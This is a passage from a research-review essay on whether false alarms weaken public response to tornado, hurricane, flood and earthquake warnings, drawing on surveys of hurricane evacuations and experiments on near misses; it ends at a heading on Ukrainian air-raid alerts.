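Donna, who lived in an Albany mobile home park, went through a night of false alarms in which her phone kept going off and her family kept jumping in and out of the closet. By morning she had decided to stay home for the next storm, which looks like a cry-wolf effect developing over a few hours. Then she heard a television forecaster tell people in trailer parks to get to safety within the hour. As she remembered it, he said that the storm *would* hit, not that it might. She turned off the oven, took her family to a friend's brick house in the next county, and urged her neighbors to leave as well. One of them, Devon, who had stayed home through every storm for about 19 years, also left.

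These stories suggest that a person worn down by vague or repeated alerts can still respond to a specific one, at least when it comes from someone they know and trust. They don't show how often this happens.

For many of the others, the main difficulty was finding somewhere to go. Sally and James, in the same park as Donna, got into a closet and held each other while metal struck the walls. The only sturdy building Sally could think of was a Walmart some distance away. Demuth and colleagues cite a study of Alabama which found that people in mobile homes need 5 to 10 minutes longer to reach a community shelter than people in permanent homes. The extra time alone can use up most of the notice they get. *Tornado sheltering*, which describes an online survey of about 1,450 people, also notes that in some situations no safe place is available.

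If people with nowhere to shelter are concentrated in places with many false alarms, a survey will find less sheltering there, and a researcher could easily attribute this to lost trust. Nobody has established that the high death rate in mobile homes results from residents ignoring warnings, because there has been little research on how these residents respond, as Liu, Egnoto and Lim (2019) point out in *How Mobile Home Residents Understand and Respond to Tornado Warnings*.

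### Why the results conflict

A county's false alarm ratio is a poor measure of what its residents have experienced. In the Southeast, the ratio is based on an average of about 13 warnings per county. If a county's long-run ratio is 87%, all 13 warnings will be false alarms about one time in six, giving a recorded ratio of 100% by chance. Chance variation of this size would account for roughly 40% of the variation that Lim and colleagues found between respondents' counties.

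Random error in a measure like this usually makes a real effect look smaller, but a 40% reduction wouldn't be enough to reconcile the two surveys. It would move the effect that Trainor and colleagues found for a 10-point difference in the ratio from 0.82 to about 0.89, and the southeastern results still rule out an effect of that size. The true reduction could be larger, though, because counties with fewer warnings have noisier ratios.

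The county ratio became even less meaningful in October 2007, when warnings began to cover smaller areas instead of whole counties. A typical county struck by a tornado covers about 1,000 square miles, and Sutter and Simmons cite tests in which the new warnings covered 70% to 75% less ground. Since the change, a resident at one end of a county may never have been in the area covered by any of the false alarms counted in its ratio. The casualty estimates come from tornadoes before the change, when a false alarm alerted everyone in the county. Even if they were right, the effect could be smaller now, since each person hears fewer false alarms.

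It may also matter that most of the southeastern respondents lived with very high false-alarm ratios. Perhaps people lose interest in warnings as the ratio climbs from 50% to 75%, and a further rise makes no difference. The surveys can't test this, because they cover different regions, ask different questions and include few people with low ratios.

The evidence as a whole doesn't support a large effect on sheltering. The coefficient for sheltering in the table above implies that a county with a false-alarm ratio of 90% would have less than a quarter of the odds of sheltering of an otherwise similar county with a ratio of 60%. A difference that large across the country would very likely have shown up in the survey of 4,000 people in the region with the most tornado deaths, but it didn't. A small effect could easily go undetected in all of these surveys and still cause several deaths a year,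 as the lowest of the economists' casualty estimates implies.

Location data could avoid some of these problems because it records what people do, not what they remember. *Mobility as a Hazard Signal*, published online by INRIX, a company that sells traffic data, describes a University of Alabama project that compared trips and road speeds in Tuscaloosa during tornado alerts with those on normal days. People made fewer trips during tornado watches and fewer still during warnings, and traffic slowed or held steady.

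The researchers didn't look at false alarms, but the same data could show whether trips drop less after a warning that proved false than after one that came true. Comparing a town with itself would remove the differences in housing, terrain and tornado strength that affect every study described here. It still wouldn't show whether people took shelter, which matters most, since a person who cancels a trip may be in the basement or on the porch watching the sky. The researchers plan to use more detailed movement data to separate people who stayed put from people who went to a shelter.

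## Hurricane evacuations after an earlier one proved unnecessary

Researchers rarely know who took shelter during a tornado warning, but people can usually say whether they evacuated for a hurricane. Evacuees also learn whether they needed to leave, because landfall is national news and they see whether their home was damaged. People may not notice false tornado warnings in their county, but few forget spending two nights in a motel for a hurricane that went elsewhere.

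Leaving also costs far more than sheltering. *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations* (Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues, 2024) used phone location records from eight southern coastal states to track evacuation trips during twelve hurricanes between 2018 and 2023, and estimated the cost to travelers from the length of those trips. The total ranged from $11 million to more than $120 million per storm, not counting lodging. On average, this was about a tenth of the value economists would put on the lives lost in the storm, but for some weak storms with large evacuations it exceeded that value.

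If wasting money on a false alarm makes people less likely to heed later warnings, as LeClerc suspected of her students, the cry-wolf effect should be easiest to find among people who evacuated for a hurricane that missed them.

### Two orders to leave in one summer

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, and both struck North Carolina instead. Forecasters first expected Hurricane Bertha to hit South Carolina, and on July 11 the governor ordered everyone east of the Intracoastal Waterway, a channel just behind the beaches, to leave. Bertha struck North Carolina the next day with winds of 105 miles per hour. Eight weeks later forecasters expected Hurricane Fran to land near Savannah, Georgia, and then moved the predicted landfall steadily north. The governor ordered people off the coast again on September 4, when Fran could still have struck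 South Carolina. It hit Cape Fear, North Carolina, the next evening with winds of 115 miles per hour. Insured losses from Fran were $1.275 billion in North Carolina and $20 million in South Carolina.

Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, geographers at the University of South Carolina, had interviewers on the coast less than two weeks after Fran. Dow (1998) described the survey in *Crying Wolf*, an online seminar for emergency managers. The interviewers questioned residents for five to ten minutes each at the entrances of grocery and discount stores. They spoke to 128 people in Hilton Head, in the south of the state, and 143 in Myrtle Beach, in the north. About three-quarters of those approached agreed to talk.

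In these two towns 42% of the people had left for Bertha and 60% left for Fran, so more people left after the false alarm than before it. That proves little, since Fran was the stronger storm. It is more useful to know that 76% did the same thing both times. If the same people are behind all three percentages, simple arithmetic gives the rest:

| | Left for Fran | Stayed for Fran |
|---|---|---|
| **Left for Bertha** | 39% | 3% |
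| **Stayed for Bertha** | 21% | 37% |

Only the 3% in the top right, about eight people, behaved as the cry-wolf effect predicts, by evacuating unnecessarily once and then not evacuating the next time.

The interviewers also asked whether people would leave if another hurricane approached. About a third said yes, 48% said it depended, and 21% said no. Among those who said no, the largest group thought their homes were safe, others had to work, and a few gave the reason "Government leaders cried wolf too often." Of those who said no, 81% had stayed for both storms, so they hadn't evacuated unnecessarily that summer. Only about 4% of all the people interviewed had left at least once that summer and now said they wouldn't.

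People who said it depended usually cited the storm's strength, its path, and whether it would hit them directly or cause flooding. Fewer than 2% mentioned an order from the governor or local officials.

Dow and Cutter concluded that crying wolf played "only a minor role" in people's evacuation decisions. Dow was more worried about the residents who would not leave for any storm. She put their share at almost a third, although only 21% had answered no.

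The results on trust are harder to interpret. Dow and Cutter reasoned that if the first false alarm had damaged trust, people would rate their sources as less reliable by the second storm. But the share who named the media as their most reliable source rose. About 15% to 18% named the Weather Channel, a cable network, and only 6% to 8% named the governor's office. In notes to the seminar, Dow describes a "significant reduction" in officials' credibility. But nobody had asked these residents about officials before Bertha, so the low rating may predate the false alarms. It did not stop people from leaving, because they were mostly judging the storm for themselves.

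### The same two storms, one state further north

Earl Baker, a geographer at Florida State University, also surveyed people about Bertha and Fran, for the US Army Corps of Engineers. *Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina* (Baker 1997) reports telephone interviews from January 1997 with 815 residents, about half around Myrtle Beach and half in southeastern North Carolina. Bertha was a false alarm for the South Carolinians but a real hurricane for the North Carolinians, and Fran threatened both, which allows a comparison that Dow and Cutter's two towns can't provide.

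| | South Carolina (Bertha missed) | North Carolina (Bertha struck) |
|---|---|---|
| Left for Bertha | 34% | 44% |
| Left for Fran | 49% | 57% |
| Left for Fran, of those who had left for Bertha | 89% | 91% |
| Left for Fran, of those who had stayed for Bertha | 29% | 28% |
| Left for Bertha, of those who heard they must | 56% | 81% |
| Left for Fran, of those who heard they must | 70% | 90% |

The third row matters most. If an unnecessary evacuation discourages people, South Carolinians who had left for Bertha should have been less willing to leave again than North Carolinians who had left for it. The gap is two percentage points. The samples are small (about 126 and 162 evacuees), so the true gap could be as large as about nine points, but that would still not be a collapse in response. The last two rows are also evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because compliance rose after an order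 that had proved unnecessary among South Carolinians who understood that they were under an order to leave.

The comparison between the states is imperfect. Bertha was a moderate hurricane, so many North Carolina evacuees presumably came home to intact houses and may have felt they had wasted a trip too. More of them also lived right on the beach, where people leave more readily.

Baker asked those who stayed for Fran why they had done so. Most felt safe, or thought the storm would miss them or was too weak to hurt them. Having left unnecessarily in the past was one of several answers that each came from fewer than 10% of people, and mostly from 5% or less. (The others included looters, traffic and having nowhere to go.)

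One reason for the small effect may be that evacuating was not inconvenient enough to discourage people from doing it again. Of the South Carolinians who left for Bertha, 59% went to friends or relatives, 24% to a hotel or motel and 3% to a public shelter. More than 40% stayed in their own county.

These surveys rely on memory, and Baker's interviewers called six months after Bertha. Both surveys asked people about the two storms in a single conversation, so anyone who wanted to seem consistent could have adjusted one answer to match the other. A proper test requires questioning the same people after one hurricane and again after the next, which researchers have seldom done.

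Dow and Cutter studied the state's response again when Hurricane Floyd threatened it in 1999, publishing *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd* (2000). Later researchers cite both this work and the study of Bertha and Fran as evidence that false alarms matter little.

### Unnecessary evacuations in the survey record

In 1991, Baker reviewed 15 studies carried out since 1960, covering 12 hurricanes. He found that the best predictors of leaving were the danger of the location, official notices, living in a mobile home, people's own sense of risk, the severity of the storm, and cues such as neighbors packing up. According to *An In-Person Survey Investigating Public Perceptions of and Responses to Hurricane Rita* (Zhang, Morss and colleagues, 2007), he also concluded that unnecessary evacuations play only a minor role in coastal residents' decisions.

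A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, gives the claim a number. Huang, Lindell and Prater (2016), in *Who Leaves and Who Stays*, combined 38 studies of real hurricanes and 11 of hypothetical ones. They single out official warnings, mobile homes, risk areas, the sight of the storm or of other people leaving, and the expectation of severe personal harm as factors with consistent effects. Huang (2014), in *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita*, a dissertation with an earlier version of the analysis, gives figures for each factor. These are for real hurricanes:

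| Factor | Studies | Statistically significant results | Average correlation with leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official warning or order | 16 | 14 toward leaving | 0.36 |
| Seeing peers leave | 8 | 8 toward leaving | 0.32 |
| Living in a risk area | 19 | 16 toward leaving | 0.17 |
| Storm intensity | 8 | 8 toward leaving | 0.07 |
| Any earlier hurricane experience | 17 | 4 toward leaving, 1 toward staying | 0.02 |
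| Earlier unnecessary evacuation | 5 | 4 toward staying | −0.06 |

Suppose that half the people in a survey once evacuated unnecessarily, and that half of all respondents leave this time. A correlation of −0.06 then means that 47% of those who once evacuated unnecessarily leave, compared with 53% of the rest. On the same scale, an official order makes a difference of 36 percentage points.

An unnecessary evacuation probably makes people slightly less likely to leave for a later hurricane, but this effect has not been measured well. Four of five studies found it, but the average effect is small, and its plausible range, from −0.15 to 0.04, includes zero. The five results also differ from one another by more than chance would explain, and the studies had only about 2,000 respondents in all.

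The correlation's negative sign is also puzzling. In Baker's data, people who had left once were about three times as likely to leave the next time as people who had stayed. Everyone who has evacuated unnecessarily has left before, so the correlation should be clearly positive. Perhaps wasted trips deter enough people to cancel out the habit of leaving, in which case the true effect is larger than −0.06 suggests. Or perhaps some surveys recorded how much a wasted trip concerned people, and those who mentioned it were explaining why they had stayed. It's hard to tell, because Huang defines the experience only as evacuating from an area that the hurricane then missed.

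False alarms may do so little visible harm partly because a new official order can prompt far more people to leave than an earlier false alarm deters. Gellman and colleagues found in phone records that people accepted nearly twice the cost to get away under a mandatory order as under no order, while voluntary orders had no detectable effect. An official who responds to a false alarm by making the next order voluntary could therefore lose more evacuees than the false alarm would have deterred.

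### When the evacuation itself goes badly

Many people who left for Bertha had an easy trip, but leaving for Hurricane Rita in September 2005 was much harder. Rita approached Texas a month after Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans, and forecasts several days ahead showed it hitting near the middle of the state's coast. Houston's mayor told people not to "follow the example of New Orleans". About 2.5 million people left, twice as many as planners had expected, and traffic backed up for 100 miles. Many spent close to a day stuck on the road, short of fuel, food and water. Rita then turned and came ashore near the Louisiana border, leaving Galveston with mostly minor damage and Houston with almost none.

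Six months later, Zhang and colleagues sent students to interview 120 people in Galveston, Houston, and the Beaumont–Port Arthur area, where Rita did serious damage. Of the 111 who had evacuated, 62 said they would do something differently next time, and more than half of those 62 said they would leave earlier. Eleven evacuees, about 10%, said they definitely or probably wouldn't leave again.

Eight of those eleven lived in the Galveston area, which officials had evacuated and the storm had largely spared. That is about one in seven of the evacuees there, compared with about one in twenty elsewhere. This fits the cry-wolf claim, but a difference this size among so few people could easily be chance. Three of the eleven had left mainly because relatives talked them into it and a fourth because he had volunteered to drive others, so some of them had never felt in danger.

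People still had high confidence in hurricane forecasts. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the confidence they would have in future forecasts at an average of 4.3, although the interviewers had just reminded them that the earlier forecasts put Rita's landfall too far west.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that false alarms may help people plan future evacuations, but their evidence doesn't strongly support this. More than half the respondents said Katrina had influenced their decision, and the pictures from New Orleans were still fresh when students interviewed them. The students approached whoever they met on beaches and piers and in stores. People also tend to overstate how readily they would evacuate when a storm is hypothetical.

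Hurricane Ike struck Galveston in 2008, three years after Rita, and many residents stayed. *Should I Stay or Should I Go* compares pairs of neighbors in similar circumstances, one who left for Ike and one who didn't. Those who stayed saw the hurricane as less of a threat than getting caught in traffic, and Rita's traffic jams may well be the reason. They also felt experienced, had sturdy houses and wanted to protect their property. In a separate set of 49 interviews in Galveston and nearby Kemah, summarized by Focus on Floods, only about a fifth of people said that evacuation orders had influenced them.

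If the jams did keep people home, the effect differs from the one in the fable, because someone who dreads the highway can believe the forecast and still stay. Fewer false alarms would help only by sparing people some of the jams, whereas better traffic plans would help directly. Dow noticed a milder version on Hilton Head, which has a single route off the island. Confusion during the Bertha evacuation caused a large traffic jam, and some people decided to wait. By the time they might have left, it was clear that Bertha would land much further north, so they never went. Because waiting turned out well, it could encourage them to wait in a later storm, when the only road out might be jammed again.

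It is unclear how much cost and traffic affect whether people evacuate. In Huang's table of studies of real hurricanes, none of four studies found that expecting traffic jams made people significantly less likely to leave. Two studies found a slight positive correlation between expecting expense and leaving, probably because people planning to leave are the ones who think about hotel bills. Expense and traffic may delay people more than they deter them. *Factors Affecting Households' Evacuation Departure Timing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed answers from 1,036 households threatened by Katrina or Rita. Among inland Texans who evacuated, those who worried about money or expected obstacles on the way left later. Neither factor stood out for coastal households.

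Nearly 7 million people evacuated for Hurricane Irma in 2017, the largest hurricane evacuation in US history. Michigan Public (2018) reported that the forecast track shifted from Florida's east coast to its Gulf coast while they were deciding whether to leave, and that traffic clogged the main highways. Using Irma to test the cry-wolf effect would take a second survey of the same people after the next storm, because the number of evacuees doesn't show how the experience affected them.

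The reasons people give for staying have changed little. *Governing* reported that after four hurricanes struck Florida in 2004, Baker's interviewers heard the same two main answers he had heard in the Carolinas, that people thought the storm would miss them or that their house would withstand it. South Carolina Public Radio (2019) spoke to a woman in Myrtle Beach who seemed cavalier about staying until she explained that she was a nurse and couldn't leave.

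### Ian, Helene and Milton

When Hurricane Ian approached Florida in September 2022, many people in and around Fort Myers stayed because they thought it would miss them. They had some reason to think so. Paxton, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of COVID-19 Conditions on Resident Evacuation Behavior During Hurricane Ian*, point out that the forecast cone was centered on St. Petersburg 48 and 24 hours before landfall. Ian came ashore at the cone's southern edge, and people tend to put too much weight on the middle. The storm killed about 150 people in Florida, the most in Lee County, which ordered its evacuation only about 32 hours before landfall.

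Paxton and colleagues surveyed 2,195 Floridians online and compared each person's reported county and evacuation zone with the official orders. Of the 1,043 who lived in mandatory evacuation zones, 32.4% had stayed home. Nearly a fifth of those who stayed didn't know there was an order, so fatigue with warnings may not explain their decision. Half of all participants said that having a pet had significantly influenced their decision.

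Being unaware of an order was probably much more common than that. Stopa and Schumacher (2025), in *Awareness and Action*, matched another survey to a database of every evacuation order in Florida and found that 44% of the people under an order didn't know about it. Respondents to the first survey were unusually well educated and were recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, who included government officials, so they were more likely to have heard of the orders. People who never learn of an order can't be ignoring it because the last one was wrong, so counting everyone who stays as a skeptic will exaggerate the cry-wolf effect.

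Surveys after deadly storms also have a bias in the other direction, because they reach only survivors. Fourteen people died in the small town of Fort Myers Beach. Anyone there who stayed because earlier warnings were false alarms may be missing from every survey of Ian. The bias matters less for Bertha and Fran in South Carolina, where both storms missed the towns surveyed.

Hurricane Helene came ashore in northern Florida on September 26, 2024, and caused catastrophic floods as far inland as North Carolina and Tennessee. Hurricane Milton struck Florida's Gulf coast 13 days later. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Hurricane Evacuation Patterns Differ Based on Where the Storm Hits* compares anonymous phone data from the areas each storm affected. It reports that travel out of the region rose by only 5% in the three days before Helene's landfall, but by 29% in the three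 days before Milton's.

Milton does not test the effect of a false alarm, because Helene had just flooded much of the same coast. A couple on the barrier island of Manasota Key had stayed home for Helene, watched the water rise and resolved never to do it again. They left for Milton, as did almost everyone else on the island. This is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, since people were more willing to leave because the last warning had come true. The 5% figure isn't evidence of fatigue either, since Helene mainly affected inland counties, where people have little experience of evacuating and may think they are safe from hurricanes.

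Officials were also unusually blunt before Milton. Tampa's mayor told people in the path that if they stayed, "you are going to die". Three days after landfall, the Miami Herald's *Florida's hurricane-weary Gulf Coast residents evacuated for Milton. How lives were saved* (2024) reported that officials had so far attributed no deaths to storm surge, usually the main cause of hurricane deaths, and that experts gave the evacuation much of the credit.

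Milton may still have created a good test of the cry-wolf effect. It came ashore about 25 miles south of the track that would have driven a large storm surge up Tampa Bay, and its winds pulled water out of the bay instead. Bayside residents who evacuated had heard the strongest possible warning and came home to find there had been no surge, while evacuees farther south came home to wrecked houses. If researchers follow phones from both places through the next evacuation order, they can compare people who left for the same storm, two weeks after Hurricane Helene, and who differ mainly in whether the warning came true for them.

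## Near misses: when a mild outcome is read as proof of safety

Residents who fled Tampa Bay before Milton and came home to dry houses could see that the storm had spared them, but not why. There are three possible explanations when a house survives a storm that officials warned about:

- There was no threat, because the storm could not have harmed that house on any likely track.
- The threat was real, and luck spared the house.
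- The threat was real, and protective action worked.

What the owners should do next time depends on which explanation is right.

### One storm, three undamaged houses

Hurricane Irma in 2017 could have produced all three. In the Center for Advanced Hindsight's *The Psychology of Riding it Out*, a Floridian recalls a week of reports that a Category 5 storm, the strongest kind, was heading for Miami. The city got winds closer to Category 2 and little flooding. Suppose that three households in southern Florida left for Irma and came home to undamaged houses:

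| House | Why it was undamaged | How the owners could find out |
|---|---|---|
| On high ground inland | Floodwater could not have reached it | Look up the evacuation zone |
| On low ground by the water | The storm changed course and weakened | Look up the other tracks that forecasters thought possible |
| In the windy area, with storm shutters | The shutters kept debris out of the windows | Look at a similar house without shutters |

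All three families find their furniture dry, but they can't tell why by looking at the room. The family on high ground could reasonably stay home next time. The family by the water would be making a serious mistake if they did, and so would the third family if they left the shutters in the garage.

Many evacuees leave from fairly safe places. In preliminary results reported on PreventionWeb from a survey of people before and after Hurricane Irma, almost half of those who evacuated lived outside the areas under mandatory orders. Their trips could prove unnecessary even if the forecast and the orders were both right.

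Successful protection is easily mistaken for a false alarm because the harm it prevents leaves nothing to see. The family with shutters can see the benefit only in a similar house without them, and if the whole street put up shutters there isn't one. Death tolls can mislead in the same way. Suppose officials order 100,000 people to leave, and a storm surge would kill one in 200 of those who stay. If nobody leaves, 500 people die. If 90% leave, 50 die, and someone who remembers officials talking about hundreds of deaths may conclude that they exaggerated. The better people respond to an accurate warning, the more it looks like a false one. (A family that evacuates and returns to a wrecked house won't make this mistake.)

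Some people in southwest Florida misjudged the risk from Hurricane Ian in 2022 because they had been lucky in Hurricane Irma, according to WUFT's *The Psychology of Risk* (2023). Randy Wayne White, a writer who lived on Pine Island, told the station that Irma had weakened and done less damage than people feared, and that this memory influenced his and his neighbors' decisions to ignore the evacuation orders for Ian. White gave this explanation afterwards, and the surveys after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran found few people who reasoned that way.

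In the same report, Tom Larsen of CoreLogic, a risk-analysis company, warns that officials who call too many evacuations will lose people's confidence. But fewer orders would have prevented the Pine Island problem only if officials had known in advance that Irma would weaken. In a briefing note published by the Global Disaster Preparedness Center, Mackie compares a sound warning to fire insurance, which isn't a waste of money just because the house never burns down.

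### Experiments on lucky escapes

Robin Dillon, who studies risk at Georgetown University, defines a near miss as an event in which a person faces a real risk of disaster but escapes it by chance. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) tested how near misses affect later precautions.

In the first study, people decided whether to buy flood insurance after some of them had learned of an earlier near miss with flood damage. Those who had learned of it bought less insurance, and some bought none. This was true of participants from the general public and of people with a professional or personal interest in risk and natural disasters, so knowing the subject was not enough to prevent the effect.

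In the second study, on whether to evacuate for a hurricane, Dillon and colleagues also varied the stated probability that the storm would do damage. People with near-miss information were less willing to evacuate, and the effect was still strong when participants were told the probability.

Escaping damage in past storms is a poor reason to stay for the next one. Suppose a coastal house has a 10% chance of serious damage in each hurricane that brings an evacuation order. The chance of getting through three such storms undamaged is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Most residents of such houses will therefore have no damage after three storms, but their risk in the fourth will still be 10%. If they already know that their own house has a 10% risk, their past escapes tell them nothing more about it.

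Real residents usually don't know the odds of harm, so a clean record is some evidence that their house is safe, though weak evidence if harm was unlikely each time. An engineer who knows how often near misses turn into accidents will treat each one as a reminder of the danger, but someone who doesn't know may reasonably take it as a small sign that accidents are rare. Like the engineer, the participants in the second study knew the odds, but they still became less careful.

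Alternatively, they may have accepted a figure such as 10% for houses in general but assumed that a house with a clean record was sturdier than average. That would be an ordinary inference, though probably a stronger one than the evidence justified.

People in these experiments became less careful even without a false warning. Someone can trust the forecaster completely, agree that the hurricane is coming, and still stay home because the last one did no harm. This differs from the cry-wolf effect, and official records won't show it, since thousands of people can remember a lucky escape after one accurate hurricane warning. Raising the warning threshold would not correct their impression of the danger.

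### What changes, the odds or the feeling

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), an earlier paper about organizations, distinguishes the risk people feel from the risk they calculate. It argues that managers count a near miss as a success and so feel safer, which makes near misses harder to learn from than obvious failures.

In *Close encounters*, Dillon applies the distinction to storms. Risk combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, and Dillon believes a near miss changes how dangerous the event seems, not how likely people think it is. This would explain why telling people the probability did not remove the effect. It would also mean that a more accurate probability forecast won't reassure or alarm people who judge the danger from memory.

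A later experiment complicates this account. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley repeated the hurricane test and measured two traits that might explain the result. People's general willingness to take risks was the same whatever they had learned about the past, but their general optimism was higher after a near miss without visible damage, and that difference statistically accounted for the effect on precautions. Optimism means expecting things to turn out well, which sounds closer to a belief about likelihood than to a feeling about how bad a storm would be. People who stay home may not know which of the two influenced them, and the experiments don't settle it.

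### A disaster that almost happened

A near miss can also make people more cautious, depending on how they see it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes between seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, which suggests that the house or town is *resilient*, and as one that almost occurred, which suggests that it is *vulnerable*. People who took the resilient view underestimated later danger and took more risks, while the vulnerable view counteracted this and encouraged precautions. The study found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

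The difference came from the description of the earlier event. In the resilient version, nothing bad had happened. The vulnerable version included harm, or how close the event had come to causing it. Neither version changed the probability of the next disaster. A local official could truthfully describe Irma either way, by saying that the town came through without damage or that the surge stopped just short of the houses.

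In the 2015 experiment, people who learned of a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who learned nothing about the past. People whose near miss came with some salient harm behaved about the same as those who learned nothing. Mentioning the harm, as the vulnerable wording does, seems to cancel the false comfort without making people more careful than they would have been with no history. An emergency manager who tells residents how close the last storm came should probably expect to undo some complacency and not much more.

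Dillon and Tinsley then tested messages about the hazard's risk meant to offset the near-miss effect. Dillon advises officials that facts about costs and probabilities may not persuade people, because people with different histories will interpret the same facts differently. She suggests telling residents who came through unharmed what could have happened to them.

Some people may tend to interpret near misses the same way, however they are described. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* (2017) presents a questionnaire, developed with 298 people recruited online, that measures this tendency as a personality trait. If it is a stable trait, the average result of an experiment masks differences between people, and the same message may reassure some residents and worry others.

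Dillon calls it an open question which view wins when residents who felt lucky talk with neighbors who felt safe. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* reports an experiment on a related question, whether company changes how people learn. Participants decided over several rounds whether to evacuate. Those in a network with other people were more likely to evacuate in the second round if the first had ended in disaster than if it had been quiet, while the first round made no significant difference among people who decided alone. Conversation may therefore strengthen the lesson of a mild outcome as well as a bad one.

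### Hurricane Dorian and other real escapes

Most of the experimental evidence comes from Dillon, Tinsley and their collaborators, and it is based largely on hypothetical scenarios. Surveying people during a real threat and again after it has passed would be a better test.

Hurricane Dorian was a near miss for Florida in 2019. Forecasters first predicted landfall in the middle of the state's east coast, then a turn away from the coast, and Dorian never came ashore in Florida. Over five days while it approached, interviewers telephoned 871 people in flood-prone areas of the state, and 255 of them answered again several months later. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

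The study measured how worried people were about a flood at home, whether they thought a flood likely enough to be concerned about its consequences, how often they expected one, and what the repairs would cost. Only worry changed significantly, falling from an average of 2.6 to 2.4.

Dillon's account predicts this pattern, in which worry fell but the estimated odds did not change. But the evidence is thin. With four measures, one is fairly likely to change by chance, and the result (p = 0.017) would not pass the usual correction for testing four at once. There was also no survey before Dorian formed, so worry may simply have returned to normal after rising while the hurricane was offshore. The near miss would matter for later storms only if worry fell below its usual level, which the survey can't show.

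Two other results from Dorian fit the experiments poorly. People were more willing to take risks in general after the storm had gone, while in the 2015 experiment this trait was stable. People whose homes had flooded in the past were also more likely than others to feel less worried afterwards, but they had been more worried to begin with, so their worry may simply have had more room to decrease. De Wolf and colleagues didn't report whether people would evacuate the next time, which would be the most useful finding for forecasters.

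*Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* (2026) describes research on aftershock warnings following the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Residents who had suffered little damage in the main shock tended to assume that later shocks would also do them little harm, which psychologists call normalization bias. This research complements the scenarios because the hazard and the warnings were real.

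People react differently to near misses from terrorism. Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) combined a field study with two laboratory studies and found that public concern rises after a near-miss attack and then declines with time, much as it does after a successful one. A hurricane that turns out to sea is less frightening than a bomb that fails to go off, because the bomb is still evidence that somebody attempted an attack. This suggests that near misses reassure people mainly when nothing about them looks like an attack on their own safety.

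### Sandbags and the credit they get

People can also overestimate how much their preparations protected them. *Hurricane risk perception drops after storms hit, study shows* (Binns, 2024) describes research on households in Texas and Florida over five years that included Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Michael. Many people stocked up on food and medical supplies, put out sandbags or installed shutters.

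*A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior* surveyed the same representative sample repeatedly, which few hurricane studies have done. People who took protective steps saw less risk to themselves afterward. On average, people did not think the future danger from hurricanes was growing, and few made their homes more storm-proof or held flood insurance.

Part of the drop in perceived risk is sensible, as the paper acknowledges, because preparation does reduce the danger. But while shutters make a house safer in high wind and a first aid kit helps with minor injuries, neither keeps out four feet of water. A household that prepared for Irma and had no flood may feel that it can handle hurricanes, even though its preparations were never tested by a flood.

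A mild outcome can even come with rising danger, as some flood alerts show. French officials set the alert level for a whole département (an administrative area the size of a large county), so a flood can strike one part and leave most residents thinking the alert was false. *VigiFlood* (2020), which evaluates a game about flood vigilance, points out that heavy rain without a flood may leave the soil saturated and the rivers high. The next rain is then more likely to cause a flood, so residents should be more vigilant after such an alert.

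Before playing the game, 17.65% of respondents said they were less vigilant after an apparent false alert. After playing, that share fell, and the share who intended always to be vigilant rose from 58.82% to 67.65%. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 34 people, in which case the rise would be three people. Respondents answered right after playing, so we don't know whether the effect would last until the next flood.

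### The earthquake that didn't come

People can argue about whether most storm warnings were wrong, but Iben Browning's earthquake forecast clearly was. Browning, who worked in New Mexico and called himself a climatologist, forecast a 50-50 chance of a major earthquake on the New Madrid fault, which runs beneath southeastern Missouri and neighboring states. The Southeast Missourian gives the window as five days starting on December 1, 1990, and most people focused on December 3. Browning had no formal training in seismology, and nearly all seismologists rejected his theory that tidal forces at certain alignments put extra stress on the Earth.

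The forecast spread anyway. According to the Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the “earthquake”*, The Commercial Appeal ran a daily series called "Quake Watch", with a cracked-earth logo and a disclaimer that experts had discounted the prediction. By early December, reporters had filled the motels in the small town of New Madrid and were interviewing each other. A Kentucky editor banned earthquake news from his paper in November because he thought the media had helped create the fear. KBIA's *30 Years Later* (2020) reports that people across the region stocked up on emergency supplies.

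No earthquake came. A quiet week doesn't refute a 50-50 forecast, since half of such forecasts should fail even if the method works. If a resident had given Browning a one in five chance of having a sound method, Bayes' rule would lower that only to about one in nine. But few people remember a forecast by its odds, and eight years later residents remembered that the day had passed without a tremor.

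The sociologist John Farley ran four surveys in the region, some before the date Browning predicted and some after, according to the bookseller Menrva Books' description of his book. The Southeast Missourian (1998) reported that Farley had concluded residents were not much worried about a major earthquake on the fault. Browning had been wrong about the date, but the fault was as capable of a large earthquake as before.

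Preparedness may have improved nonetheless. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *December 3, 1990* credits Browning with increasing earthquake awareness and disaster preparation in the region. This is possible because some precautions outlast the fear that prompted them. A water heater strapped to the wall in November 1990 would protect a house for years, whatever its owner came to think of the forecast. A tornado warning has no such lasting benefit, because people have to act again each time.

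Neither observation isolates the effect of the failed prediction. Worry about earthquakes fades when none occur, so eight quiet years alone could have produced the calm that Farley found. The case is also an odd test of trust in experts, because seismologists had correctly said that Browning was wrong. A resident who had followed the argument had reason to trust them more in January 1991 than before, but someone who remembered only that "they" had predicted an earthquake would have trusted experts less.

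## Where repeated alarms did wear response down, and what slowed the decline

False alarms seem to weaken the response to storm warnings only a little, but most people don't hear many storm warnings. People who live under bombardment or near a faulty siren hear alarms far more often, and some of them have largely stopped responding.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

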